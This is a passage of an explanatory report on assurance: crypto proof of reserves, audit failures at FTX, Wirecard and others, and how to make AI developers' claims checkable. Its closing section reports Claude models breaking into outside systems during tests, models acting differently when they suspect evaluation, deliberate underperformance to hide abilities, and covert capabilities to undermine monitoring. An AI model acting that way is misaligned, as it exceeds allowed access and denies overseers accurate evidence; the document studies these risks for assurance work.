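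The exchange then uses *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It proves that no balance is negative. It also takes a large set of blockchain addresses, most belonging to strangers, and commits to the total held at the addresses it controls without revealing which ones they are. It then proves that its assets cover its liabilities. In tests with two million customers, the proof took a few hours to compute and took up less than 20 gigabytes, so a large exchange could have produced one every day.

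Hiding the addresses makes it easier for two exchanges to use the same coins in both their proofs. Provisions has an optional extension to prevent this, in which each exchange publishes a disguised version of every key it uses. The same key always produces the same disguised value, so any overlap is visible. All the exchanges have to base their proofs on the same block of the blockchain, or they could move coins from one exchange to another between proofs. The extension can't detect coins borrowed from a private lender who doesn't publish a proof.

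After the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, developers began to combine Merkle sum trees with newer, general-purpose zero-knowledge systems. *SNARKed Merkle Sum Tree* describes one such design, based on Buterin's proposal, and PSE's *From CEX to CCEX with Summa Part 1* introduces another. The exchange proves that it built the tree correctly, so a negative balance can no longer go undetected because of careless software, and customers learn nothing about neighbouring accounts in the tree. Similar methods work for assets. *Applications Of Zero-Knowledge Proofs On Bitcoin* (2025) describes how someone can prove that they control an unspent amount above a chosen threshold without revealing which coins they hold.

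None of this prevents an exchange from omitting customers. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) explains that an exchange can leave accounts out of the tree and still produce a mathematically valid proof. The proof covers only the accounts the exchange included, so customers still have to check that theirs are among them.

### What every version leaves out

Suppose the exchange owes customers 20 coins, has only 12, and borrows 8 the day before the snapshot. Its proof will show 20 coins against 20 owed, and every customer's check will pass. But it also owes 8 coins to the lender, who is not a customer and so does not appear in the tree. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that no snapshot-based design, including their own, prevents this. The tree omits unpaid taxes, wages, bank loans and court judgments for the same reason.

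Being able to sign for coins is also different from owning them. Dagher and colleagues point out that an accomplice could sign with his own keys on the exchange's behalf, without intending to let customers have the coins. Asking the exchange to gather everything at one address would not rule this out, because spending from that address might require the accomplice's agreement. If a thief has copied a key, the exchange can still produce valid signatures until the thief moves the coins.

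Proof of reserves also omits legal claims on the assets. Chainlink's *Exploring Proof of Solvency and Liability Verification Systems* notes that the exchange may have pledged the same reserves as collateral for something else, and that a proof does not establish who gets paid first in a bankruptcy. If the exchange's parent company has borrowed against the coins, a proof covering only the exchange's wallets and customers will not show the loan. Accountants have to read contracts and ask lenders to find these claims.

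### Mazars and Binance

Soon after FTX collapsed, Binance, the world's largest exchange, hired the South African branch of the accounting firm Mazars. *Binance POR Report 7 December 2022* (Mazars, 2022) covers Binance's bitcoin, including "wrapped" versions on other blockchains, at the end of 22 November. This was an agreed-upon-procedures engagement, so Mazars gave no opinion and was not required to be independent of Binance.

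Mazars looked up the balances on the blockchains itself, had Binance move coins on instruction, and built a Merkle tree in which customers could check their accounts. For some wallets, however, it relied on labels from public blockchain-search websites, which add labels on request without checking who has the keys. To establish what Binance owed, Mazars inspected the scripts that extracted customers' balances and watched managers run them, but it relied on the managers' explanation of the settings.

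The report gives two ratios for the same coins:

| | Bitcoin | Coins held as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Coins Binance held | 582,486 | |
| Owed to customers | 597,602 | 97% |
| Owed after subtracting loans to customers | 575,742 | 101% |

The difference comes from 21,860 bitcoin that Binance had lent to customers. Binance said the coins came from other customers' savings products and that the terms of those products allowed the lending. It still owed those savers their bitcoin, so the coins it had on hand covered 97% of what customers could claim. The 101% figure is reasonable only if the borrowers repay, or if Binance can sell their collateral for enough to replace the coins. The collateral was held in other assets, which the report did not cover. Mazars obtained a list of the collateral from Binance's managers but published no amounts.

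Even the 101% figure left little room for error. Mazars agreed to report discrepancies between Binance's asset records and the blockchains only if they exceeded 1%. One percent of the total was about 5,800 bitcoin, and the surplus after loans was only about 6,700.

The Block's *Binance's bitcoin reserves are collateralized 101% according to Mazars report* (2022) opened by saying Mazars had "concluded" that the reserves were fully collateralized. Forkast led with the 97% figure instead. Fortune (2023) later called the work an audit. Mazars was partly to blame for the confusion. It listed a step to "conclude whether" Binance met the definition of "collateralized", and it offered customers "reassurance" in the report's opening sentence, shortly before disclaiming any assurance.

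Blockworks' *Binance Shows ‘Proof’ It Has All Your Bitcoin* cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that the 3% gap was worth about $245 million. It also quotes Jesse Powell, co-founder of the rival exchange Kraken, who thought Binance was trying to prove collateral rather than reserves. TechCabal reported that John Reed Stark, a former SEC enforcement official, called the report's lack of an opinion and of any work on financial controls a "red flag". Fortune reported that an accounting professor called the report "worthless".

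The report was decent evidence that Binance did not have an enormous shortfall in its bitcoin holdings on 22 November, so calling it "worthless" goes too far. But it provided no evidence about Binance's other tokens or its debts to anyone except customers.

Mazars suspended all its crypto work about nine days after issuing the report. The suspension did not retract the findings, but it meant Mazars would not repeat the check a month later. In February 2023 Binance said a full audit of its balance sheet would also be delayed, and blamed the limitations of the accounting industry.

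### The regulators' warnings and the defenders' reply

The PCAOB staff's *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (March 2023) states that these reports "do not provide any meaningful assurance to investors or the public". It warns that an exchange might have borrowed the assets or might lend them out immediately afterwards, and that managers decide whether to publish the results.

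These are good reasons for caution, but the warning is too broad. The staff included reports that give reasonable assurance, partly because PCAOB standards and inspections don't cover them. An examination can still be strong without PCAOB supervision. The staff also wrote that the procedures probably leave out liabilities. This is true of many reports, but Mazars compared Binance's bitcoin with what it owed customers.

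In the bulletin, SEC staff call it a red flag when a company portrays a proof of reserves as equal or superior to an audit under PCAOB standards. They also object to terms such as "GAAP audit" and "Valuation Audit", and had seen companies describe these reports as more "precise" than audited accounts. A proof of reserves can be more precise about the number of coins at an address, but it describes the company's finances poorly.

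Defenders of cryptographic proofs reply that audits have their own weaknesses. A contributor to Coin Center, a crypto policy group, describes periodic solvency audits as manual, costly and prone to misuse. Dagher and colleagues make the stronger argument that proofs can be run more often. An exchange that secretly loses coins can keep operating until withdrawals exceed what it has left. Daily proofs would force it to find replacement coins or start cheating within a day, whereas an annual audit might not reveal the loss for many months.

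Repeating the proof can also help catch omitted accounts. If an exchange leaves out the same 50 customers every month, and each independently has a 1% chance of checking each month, the chance that someone notices within a year is 99.8%. But if the same few customers check every month and the rest never do, the chance stays at its one-month level of 39%. More frequent proofs therefore help most if the exchange also makes checking easy or automatic.

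Each customer knows what the exchange should owe them, which auditors would struggle to find out for themselves. An auditor can write to a sample of customers, but a proof of liabilities lets all of them check their own balances. Auditors are much better placed to find bank loans or pledged collateral. An exchange that wanted to be convincing would therefore commission an audit and publish a proof of liabilities.

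### Current practice

Large exchanges routinely publish these reports. According to *Crypto.com hasn't published a proof of reserves in four years* (Wise, 2026), OKX had completed 45 monthly snapshots in a row by July 2026, and Binance, Bybit and Kraken have also reported regularly since 2022. Bybit (2026) published its 36th report in June. Coinbase, a public company, relies on its audited accounts instead, though its *Proof of Liabilities Deep Dive* explores cryptographic methods.

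Crypto.com published its only platform-wide report in December 2022. Wise found that the company's website still claims one-to-one backing and promises further work with Mazars, which stopped doing such work a week after that report.

Binance's proofs of reserves were snapshots, so they could not have warned customers about the theft of October 2026, when an attacker stole billions of dollars from the exchange's hot wallets (wallets connected to the internet). White (2026), in *Attacker gets away with up to $3 billion from Binance*, put the theft at up to $5.5 billion. EconoTimes' *Binance Sets Aside More Than $6.34 Billion to Cover Breach Losses* (2026) reports that the analysis firm TRM Labs traced $6.36 billion and called the theft the largest in crypto on record.

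Binance (2026) took a new snapshot on 31 October and said that it fully backed ten major tokens. NewsBTC's *Binance Publishes New Proof-of-Reserves Snapshot Following October Attack* (2026) reports that the zero-knowledge proof needed 40 to 50 hours of computing and that Binance announced its completion on 2 November. The process was much faster than an audit could have been, and it gave customers who held those tokens something they could check.

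However, Binance had replaced only 90% of the stolen assets when it took the snapshot. The missing 10% was all in tokens outside the ten. Binance disclosed this, but a customer who saw only the successful proof would not have known. Withdrawals were still suspended on 31 October, so customers could not take out even the tokens that were fully backed. Binance said that it had paid for the replacements from its own treasury and insurance funds, but the proof would have looked the same if Binance had borrowed the tokens.

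## What a full audit adds and how audits have failed

A financial audit can uncover borrowing that a proof of reserves would miss, but auditors can overlook very large problems. FTX, whose collapse pushed other exchanges to publish proofs of reserves, had clean audit opinions on its accounts from 2019 to 2021.

### From accepting the client to signing the opinion

Suppose a software company earns $10 million a year before tax and reports that its customers owe it $15 million.

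Before accepting a company as a client, the audit firm considers whether the managers seem honest, whether the firm is independent of them, and whether its staff have the skills and time for the work. Under the American standards quoted in the SEC's *In the Matter of Francis Decker, CPA* (2026), the partner leading the audit must make sure the firm has followed its acceptance procedures and reached a sound decision.

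The auditor then sets *materiality*, the size of error that would matter to readers. A common starting point is 5% of pre-tax profit, which is $500,000 here. Several smaller errors could add up to that much, so the auditor plans the tests around a lower figure, perhaps $375,000. Some errors matter even if they are tiny, such as one that turns a small loss into a profit or hides a bribe.

The auditor next assesses risk, studying the business, its industry and its controls to work out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. For example, sales staff at the software company might backdate contracts to meet a target. Auditors must pay special attention to dealings with related parties, such as another company with the same owner, because such dealings are a convenient way to hide theft or invent profits.

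An auditor who wants to rely on a control has to test it. Suppose a manager is meant to approve every contract, and the auditor checks 25 contracts and finds all 25 approved. A control that failed 10% of the time would pass this test only about 7% of the time (0.9^25).

The auditor also tests the figures directly. To check the $15 million, they choose a sample of customers and ask each one in writing how much it owes. The auditor has to send the letters and receive the replies personally, using addresses they have checked, or the company could answer in its customers' place.

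An audit continues past the year end, until the auditor signs the report. If a large customer goes bankrupt in January, its debt was probably already worth less in December, so the company must correct the accounts. If a fire destroys the office in January, the December figures stand, but the notes may have to mention the fire. BDO Italia's 2023 work on Tether's reserves did not include a review of later events.

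The auditor must also judge whether the company can stay in business, usually for about the next year (the *going-concern* judgement). The report must disclose any substantial doubt, even if every number in the accounts is correct.

Before the audit firm issues its opinion, the company's managers sign written representations. In audits of American public companies, a reviewer from outside the audit team also checks the team's main judgements. By then the company has usually corrected the large errors the auditor found, so most audits of large companies end in a clean opinion.

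### The audit risk model

Auditors decide how much testing to do with a simple model:

**audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk**

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to stop or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it. The auditor can change only detection risk, by doing more or better work.

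Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of 5%, assumes that an error is certain to arise (inherent risk of 1.0) and expects the controls to miss half of such errors (control risk of 0.5). Detection risk can then be no higher than 0.05 ÷ (1.0 × 0.5), or 10%.

This determines how large the sample has to be. If $375,000 of the $15 million is fictitious, a dollar drawn at random has a 2.5% chance of being a fictitious one. The chance that 91 random dollars are all genuine is 0.975^91, or 10%. With worse controls, the auditor needs a larger sample:

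| Inherent risk | Control risk | Highest acceptable detection risk | Dollars to sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 5% | 119 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 10% | 91 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% | 64 |

With a 5% audit risk, more than 5% of clean opinions can be wrong. Among 100 companies with the risks in the second row, 50 would have a material error when the auditor began testing. The auditor would find 45 of these errors and miss five. If the 45 companies corrected their accounts, all 100 would get clean opinions, and 5% of those opinions would be wrong. If the 45 refused and did not get clean opinions, five of the remaining 55 opinions would be wrong, or 9%.

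In practice, many auditors rate these risks as low, moderate or high, because nobody can measure inherent risk to the nearest percent. The model also treats the risks as independent, though they often rise together. Managers who override their own controls may also be willing to forge documents for the auditor. The sampling calculation assumes that an auditor who draws a fictitious dollar will recognise it, which won't happen if the auditor accepts a forged confirmation.

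### FTX's auditors did not understand the business

FTX hired the New York firm Prager Metis in February 2021, after failing to persuade other firms to audit it. The SEC's complaint (2024) alleges that Prager Metis held a kick-off meeting before it had finished deciding whether to take the client. Partners warned that the firm had too little experience with crypto exchanges and that FTX had almost no financial reporting function. One partner noticed what looked like billions of dollars in unrecorded assets. The lead partner went ahead, acknowledging that staffing would be "somewhat on the fly".

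FTX told customers to deposit dollars by wiring them to bank accounts belonging to Alameda, a trading firm that Sam Bankman-Fried also owned. FTX's auditor, Prager Metis, had documents showing this. But the lead partner later said he had thought customers sent their cash "into the blockchain", and the audit plan did not cover whether Alameda kept the money separate from its own.

By the end of 2021, FTX's accounts showed that Alameda owed it $1.2 billion, about 44% of FTX's total assets and up from nothing a year earlier. The account details included two round-number transfers of $400 million each. According to the complaint, the auditors did not meaningfully test any of the large transfers. They relied on FTX's explanation that the debt came from a "treasury management agreement", and on a statement from Bankman-Fried confirming the amount.

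Bankman-Fried owned the debtor and ran the creditor, so his statement was little better evidence than FTX's own word. He made it on 2 April 2022, the same day FTX issued the accounts with Prager Metis's clean opinion.

An auditor who understood the arrangement would have asked for Alameda's bank statements and evidence that it could repay $1.2 billion. If Alameda had refused, the auditor could have declined to give a clean opinion. This was a full audit, but in practice it left out the company at the centre of the fraud, and readers could not have known that from the opinion.

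Prager Metis paid a $745,000 penalty over FTX. In April 2026 the SEC barred the lead partner, Francis Decker, from practising before it as an accountant, though he can apply for reinstatement after two years. Both settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC found that some of the audit files contained no evidence of Decker's review, and that the firm had not formally closed either year's file before FTX collapsed, though the standards allow only 60 days to do so.

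### Wirecard's auditor did not check with the bank

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash, about a quarter of its total assets, probably did not exist. The company had said that a trustee held the cash in Asian bank accounts as security for business Wirecard did through partner companies.

EY had given Wirecard clean opinions for years. The Financial Times reported that between 2016 and 2018 EY did not ask the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the cash to confirm the balances directly. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for those years. APAS fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, such as listed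 companies and banks.

EY said that Wirecard was an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, and that even robust audit procedures may not uncover such collusion. That is true of some frauds, but here EY had missed the basic step of checking with the banks directly. When EY contacted the two Philippine banks to which the money had supposedly been moved, in 2020, they said the documents were false and Wirecard was not their customer.

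Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG in 2019 for a special investigation after the Financial Times reported on suspicious accounting. In its April 2020 report, KPMG wrote that it had not obtained adequate evidence to verify that the trustee money existed. It also could not say whether the revenue from the partner companies was real.

KPMG's report was far more useful to investors than EY's clean opinions, even though it was not an audit opinion and did not conclude that there was fraud. Auditors expect to be able to confirm cash, so when an investigator spends months trying to confirm €1 billion or more and fails, readers should take the possibility of fraud seriously. Wirecard nonetheless told investors that KPMG had found no evidence of false accounting.

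### BF Borgers did not do the work

BF Borgers was a small American firm with hundreds of public-company clients. The SEC (2024) found that its staff copied the working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The papers recorded planning meetings and reviews that never happened.

BF Borgers's audits and reviews appeared in more than 1,500 SEC filings between January 2021 and June 2023. The SEC found that at least 75% of the filings by the firm's 369 clients in that period incorporated work that did not comply with PCAOB standards. The firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, paid $14 million in total without admitting or denying the findings, and accepted permanent suspensions from practising before the SEC.

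A clean opinion gives no assurance if the auditor did no work, even though many of the clients' accounts may have been accurate. Readers could not have told from the wording that the work was missing, because audit opinions follow a standard form and describe the procedures only in general terms. They could have noticed that a small firm was signing an unusually large number of audits.

### Silicon Valley Bank failed two weeks after a clean opinion

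KPMG signed its opinion on Silicon Valley Bank's parent company on 24 February 2023. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March, after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day and tried to withdraw far more the next morning.

The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Accounting rules let a bank carry such bonds at cost if it intends and is able to hold them until they mature. The balance sheet therefore showed $91 billion of bonds at cost, but the same line gave their market value, $76 billion. The $15 billion difference was nearly as large as the group's equity of about $16 billion, so anyone who read the balance sheet carefully could have seen the danger.

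In its review, published that April, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers and board for failing to manage these risks, and its own supervisors for failing to act forcefully enough. An audit opinion does not cover whether a bank's strategy is wise. KPMG's opinion was that the accounts were fairly stated at 31 December under the accounting rules, and the collapse does not show that this opinion was wrong.

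The going-concern judgement is harder to defend, because it requires the auditor to consider the future. Deposits had already fallen during 2022, and most were above the insured limit, which gave customers a strong reason to run. If enough of them left, the bank would have to sell its bonds at a loss, so the same risk also affected whether it could hold them. KPMG gave no going-concern warning, and the only matter it singled out as especially difficult was the allowance for bad loans.

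On the other hand, the bank could still borrow against its bonds in February, and a warning from KPMG might have started the run by itself. KPMG could reasonably have concluded that the bank might fail within a year, but that this possibility did not amount to substantial doubt. Investors who took the opinion as a sign that the bank was safe were mostly relying on it for something it did not cover.

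### What inspectors find

When the PCAOB inspects audit firms, its main measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A deficiency", which means that the firm did not have enough appropriate evidence for its opinion when it signed. In 2025 inspectors reviewed parts of 780 audits at 143 firms. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives these rates:

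| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four in the US (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, over 100 public clients | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

The large firms vary too. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) puts Deloitte and EY at 5% each, PwC at 9% and KPMG at 13%, but Grant Thornton at 33% and BDO's American firm at 34%. Audits of brokerage firms did worst. Inspectors found faults in 66% of those they selected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

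A 23% deficiency rate means that 23% of the inspected audits were deficient, not that 23% of the accounts were wrong. An audit that tests too few sales is deficient even if every sale was real. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) reports, for example, that the firm had not tested any controls over the prices a consumer-goods company used to record some of its revenue. The inspection did not show that the audit opinion was incorrect in any of the three deficient Deloitte audits.

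This does not prove that those companies' accounts were right, because inspectors often cannot tell whether the accounts contain an error. They see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but have no direct access to the company's managers or books. They also review only part of each audit, so an audit in which they find no deficiency may still have problems elsewhere.

The rates do not describe the average audit either, because inspectors mostly pick audits that look risky. Of the 64 Deloitte audits inspected, they chose 48 for risk and 12 at random, and a special team picked the other four. All three deficient audits came from the risk-based group. None of the 12 random selections in 2025 or the 12 in 2024 had a Part I.A deficiency, but 24 audits is a small sample, and a clean result would still be plausible if the true deficiency rate were as high as about 12%.

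The Big Four's improvement has also raised suspicion. In 2025 and 2026 the SEC replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that chance alone explains the fall from 20% to 8% at 1 in 14,000. The post suggests, while acknowledging that this is speculation, that the board or the SEC may have removed some of the inspectors' findings. It notes that the four firms' reports are dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date.

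Much of the improvement appears to be real. Before the new chair took office, and while inspections were still under way, the acting chair said he was certain the rates would fall again, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). The Big Four's rate had also been only 12% in 2020, so 8% is low but not far below an earlier rate.

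By contrast, Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that an international group of audit regulators recorded another small increase in findings in 2025. The American figures are good evidence that the largest firms document their work better than most small ones, but weaker evidence of how much those firms improved in a single year.

### What stands behind an audit

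Audits have institutional support that most other checks lack, including settled criteria. Accounting standards define revenue, debt and thousands of other things in advance, so a company cannot choose a convenient definition as easily as a stablecoin issuer can choose its own reserve policy.

The law also requires American public companies to file audited accounts every year, including the bad years. Binance could go without further reports after Mazars stopped its crypto work, but a public company whose auditor resigns has to find another. If a public company's auditor finds a serious illegal act and the board fails to deal with it, the auditor may have to tell the SEC.

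Auditors also have strong access to company information. British law gives them a right to see a company's books at any time and makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly mislead them. American rules forbid the directors and officers of public companies from misleading auditors. An American auditor cannot search a company's offices, but it can refuse to sign the audit report the company needs.

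Auditors can also be liable for their mistakes. Investors who buy shares in an American public offering can sue the auditor if the audited accounts were materially wrong, and the auditor has to show that it investigated reasonably. Regulators therefore object when auditors shift the cost of this liability to their clients. The SEC (2024) alleged that Prager Metis had put indemnity clauses in the engagement letters for more than 200 audits, reviews and examinations, and was therefore not independent of those clients. The firm and its California affiliate agreed to pay about $1.2 million to settle the allegations.

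Finally, auditors are themselves overseen by the PCAOB, which can inspect firms, fine them and bar individuals, though its enforcement has declined. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and that penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million.

Not every audit has all of this support. FTX was a private company, so its audits fell outside the PCAOB's inspections even though Prager Metis was registered with the PCAOB. KPMG's audit of Tether also followed the standards for private companies.

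### Whether audits improve accounts

The most direct evidence comes from the corrections auditors make. Kinney and Martin (1994), in *Does Auditing Reduce Bias in Financial Reporting?*, reviewed nine studies covering more than 1,500 audits. The corrections mostly lowered the profits and assets companies first reported, as one would expect if managers tend to be optimistic and auditors restrain them. These studies don't measure what the auditors missed. They may also exaggerate the benefit of auditing, because some companies leave errors for the auditor to fix. But they don't count errors that managers avoided because they expected an audit.

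Lenders seem to value audits too. Private American companies generally aren't legally required to be audited, so researchers can compare those that are audited with those that aren't. *The Value of Auditor Assurance* (Blackwell, Noland and Winters, 1998) studied 212 bank credit agreements with small private companies and found that audited companies paid about 0.25 percentage points less interest. *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (Minnis, 2011) used a much larger database and estimated a difference of about 0.69 points. On a $5 million loan, a 0.69-point difference would save $34,500 a year, which could cover a good part of a small company's audit fee.

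Companies that choose an audit may be better run or have less to hide, and the statistical controls in these studies can only partly adjust for that. Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary Audits versus Mandatory Audits*, separated the effect of choosing an audit from the effect of the assurance it provides, using a change in British law that freed many small companies from compulsory audits in 2004. Companies that kept their audits saw their credit ratings rise, even though lenders were getting no more assurance than before. Companies that dropped them saw their ratings fall. Part of the benefit of a voluntary audit therefore comes from showing that the company is willing to have one, which it cannot show when the law requires an audit.

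## Turning statements about AI models into checkable claims

An auditor starts with accounts that the company has prepared under a published standard, but someone asked to assure a statement about an AI model usually starts with a few sentences and must first work out what the company is claiming.

### One paragraph from a system card

AI developers often publish a *system card* with a new model, describing how they tested it and what they concluded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release covers two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone, while only vetted users get direct access to Mythos. One paragraph of the summary contains at least eight claims:

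| What Anthropic wrote, in substance | Type of claim | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| It tested Mythos 5.1 in the areas its own policy lists | Record, conduct | No logs for one of the areas, or logs from another version |
| The model could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon ("CB-1") | Ability | Such people do no better with the model than without it |
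| It cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon ("CB-2") | Limit on ability | One convincing demonstration that it can |
| Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 | Record | A difference between the two set-ups |
| The model is well below Anthropic's own researchers | Limit on ability | The model does their work as well as they do |
| Its effect on the speed of AI research is in line with current trends | Measurement | Research has sped up by more than the trend |
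| Outside tests by METR gave consistent findings | Record | METR's account of its tests differs |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | Overall risk | Hard to say |

(*Misalignment* means, roughly, that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend.)

Some of these statements are easy to read as stronger than they are. Anthropic wrote that the biological safeguards are the same as before, which is different from saying they work. It held the CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty". Because it tested Mythos, the results on what the model can do carry over to Fable, but results on what the safeguards let through would not.

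Two other types of claim are common in these documents. A *safeguard* claim is that something blocks misuse. A *disposition* claim is about what the model is inclined to do, for example that it does not pursue hidden aims. The last row of the table depends on both.

### What makes a yardstick suitable

The accountants' five tests for criteria apply to all of these. Relevant criteria help readers make their decision, and complete criteria leave out nothing that could change it. Reliable criteria lead two competent assessors to much the same answer. Neutral criteria do not bias the result. Understandable criteria make the meaning of the conclusion clear to readers.

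Brown's example in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026) is that nobody can audit the claim that "the system is fair", but an assessor can audit the claim that it selects people from different groups at rates within a stated tolerance. Suppose a hiring model selects 30% of men and 27% of women. It passes with a tolerance of five percentage points and fails with a tolerance of two. An assessor could be certain of both percentages without knowing whether the model is fair. If the company chose five points after seeing the results, the criteria were not neutral.

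### Records and measurements

Claims about records are the easiest to check. Logs, dates and a fingerprint of the model file can show whether a company ran a certain test on a certain version. The usual weakness is that the records may be incomplete.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a fourth incident in a set the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those.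 This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

The claim "we found three incidents" was true in July, but "there were three incidents" was false because there had been a fourth. An assessor who rechecked a sample of the 141,000 transcripts would have missed it, because it was not in them. Auditors face the same problem when they look for unrecorded debts. They start from a source outside the company's own list, such as suppliers' invoices, and check that each item appears on the list. Here, the assessor could have started from network logs or the testing partner's records.

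A measurement claim is a claim that a test produced the reported score. An assessor can check it by recalculating the score from the logs or by repeating the test. Models can answer the same question differently each time, so the criteria have to specify the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. Otherwise, two honest assessors may get different scores.

An accurate score can still be hard to understand. Anthropic reported that 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for "evaluation awareness", up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score that high is supposed to mean that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the wording is confusing and that Anthropic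 gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. The audit is too optimistic if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, but it may be too pessimistic if the model plays along with scenarios it thinks are fake. Readers can't tell from the 43% figure which is happening.

### Limits on ability

A single success shows that a model can do something. To show that it can't, testers have to rule out the possibility that better prompts, better tools or more time would have worked.

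They also need tests that the model can still fail. In the February edition of its *Risk Report*, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate research and development in key fields, and that the risk from this was very low. It also wrote that its current assessment methods were saturating, meaning that models were scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to reveal a limit. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the "very low" rating. METR found in its full review that, with the tests saturated, the claim about ability rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Researchers who use a model every day are worth asking, but the evidence was weak on neutrality, because they work for the company making the claim, and on reliability, because another 16 might have answered differently.

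The CB-2 threshold has a similar problem. Assessors could easily disagree about whether a model "functionally" replaces an expert unless someone specifies which expert, which tasks and how often the model has to succeed. The threshold also changed in August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that month's report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that under the new wording, the threshold depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. The claim that a model "falls short of CB-2" could still be true if the model helped someone develop a new weapon in another way.

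Saying that a model is below a threshold is also different from saying that it poses little risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A reader who saw only the first conclusion could wrongly assume that METR had also endorsed the claim that the models were below the threshold.

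### Safeguards

One successful bypass disproves the claim that a safeguard blocks all misuse, so companies usually claim less. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1 (a jailbreak is a way to get a model to ignore its safeguards). How reassuring this is depends on how hard people looked and what counts as critical.

A safeguard can also work well but be switched off. Anthropic uses *classifiers*, programs that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. The February Risk Report, published during that period, listed real-time classifiers among the company's protections.

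Testing a classifier, even on many dangerous requests, does not show whether some traffic bypasses it. Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of the dangerous requests it checks but runs on only 95% of traffic. It blocks about 94% of all dangerous requests if they are spread evenly across traffic, but none if they all come through the other 5%. The assessor therefore needs a list of every route to the model, including those for staff, contractors and exempted customers, and evidence that the classifier ran on each.

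### Dispositions

It is much harder to say what evidence would disprove a claim about a model's dispositions. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic defines misalignment by what a reasonable person would object to if they fully understood the model's computation, perhaps with the help of "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". It adds that misaligned computation need not be observable.

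Mowshowitz likes this definition, and it is relevant because it captures what people worry about. But two assessors cannot apply it and expect to agree, because neither has the tools. A company could instead make a claim that is easier to check, such as "reviewers read 10,000 sessions and found no attempt to disable monitoring". That claim would be far more reliable but less relevant, because a model with hidden aims might behave well in all 10,000 sessions.

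Claims about disposition therefore depend on claims about ability. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) argues that earlier Claude models could not have hidden dangerous goals across a huge volume of use, so the lack of warning signs is evidence that they had no such goals. The argument is reasonable, but it gets weaker as models get better at hiding things. Anthropic gave it less weight for Claude Mythos Preview because that model was a larger jump in capability than previous releases. In August the company made this dependence explicit. Its Claim 1 is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

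An assessor should start with Claim 1, because if it is wrong, work on the claims that depend on it could be wasted. It is also the easier of the two to test, since testers can instruct a model to hide something and see whether the monitors catch it. However, a model might fail on purpose to conceal its abilities.

### Conduct and ISO/IEC 42001

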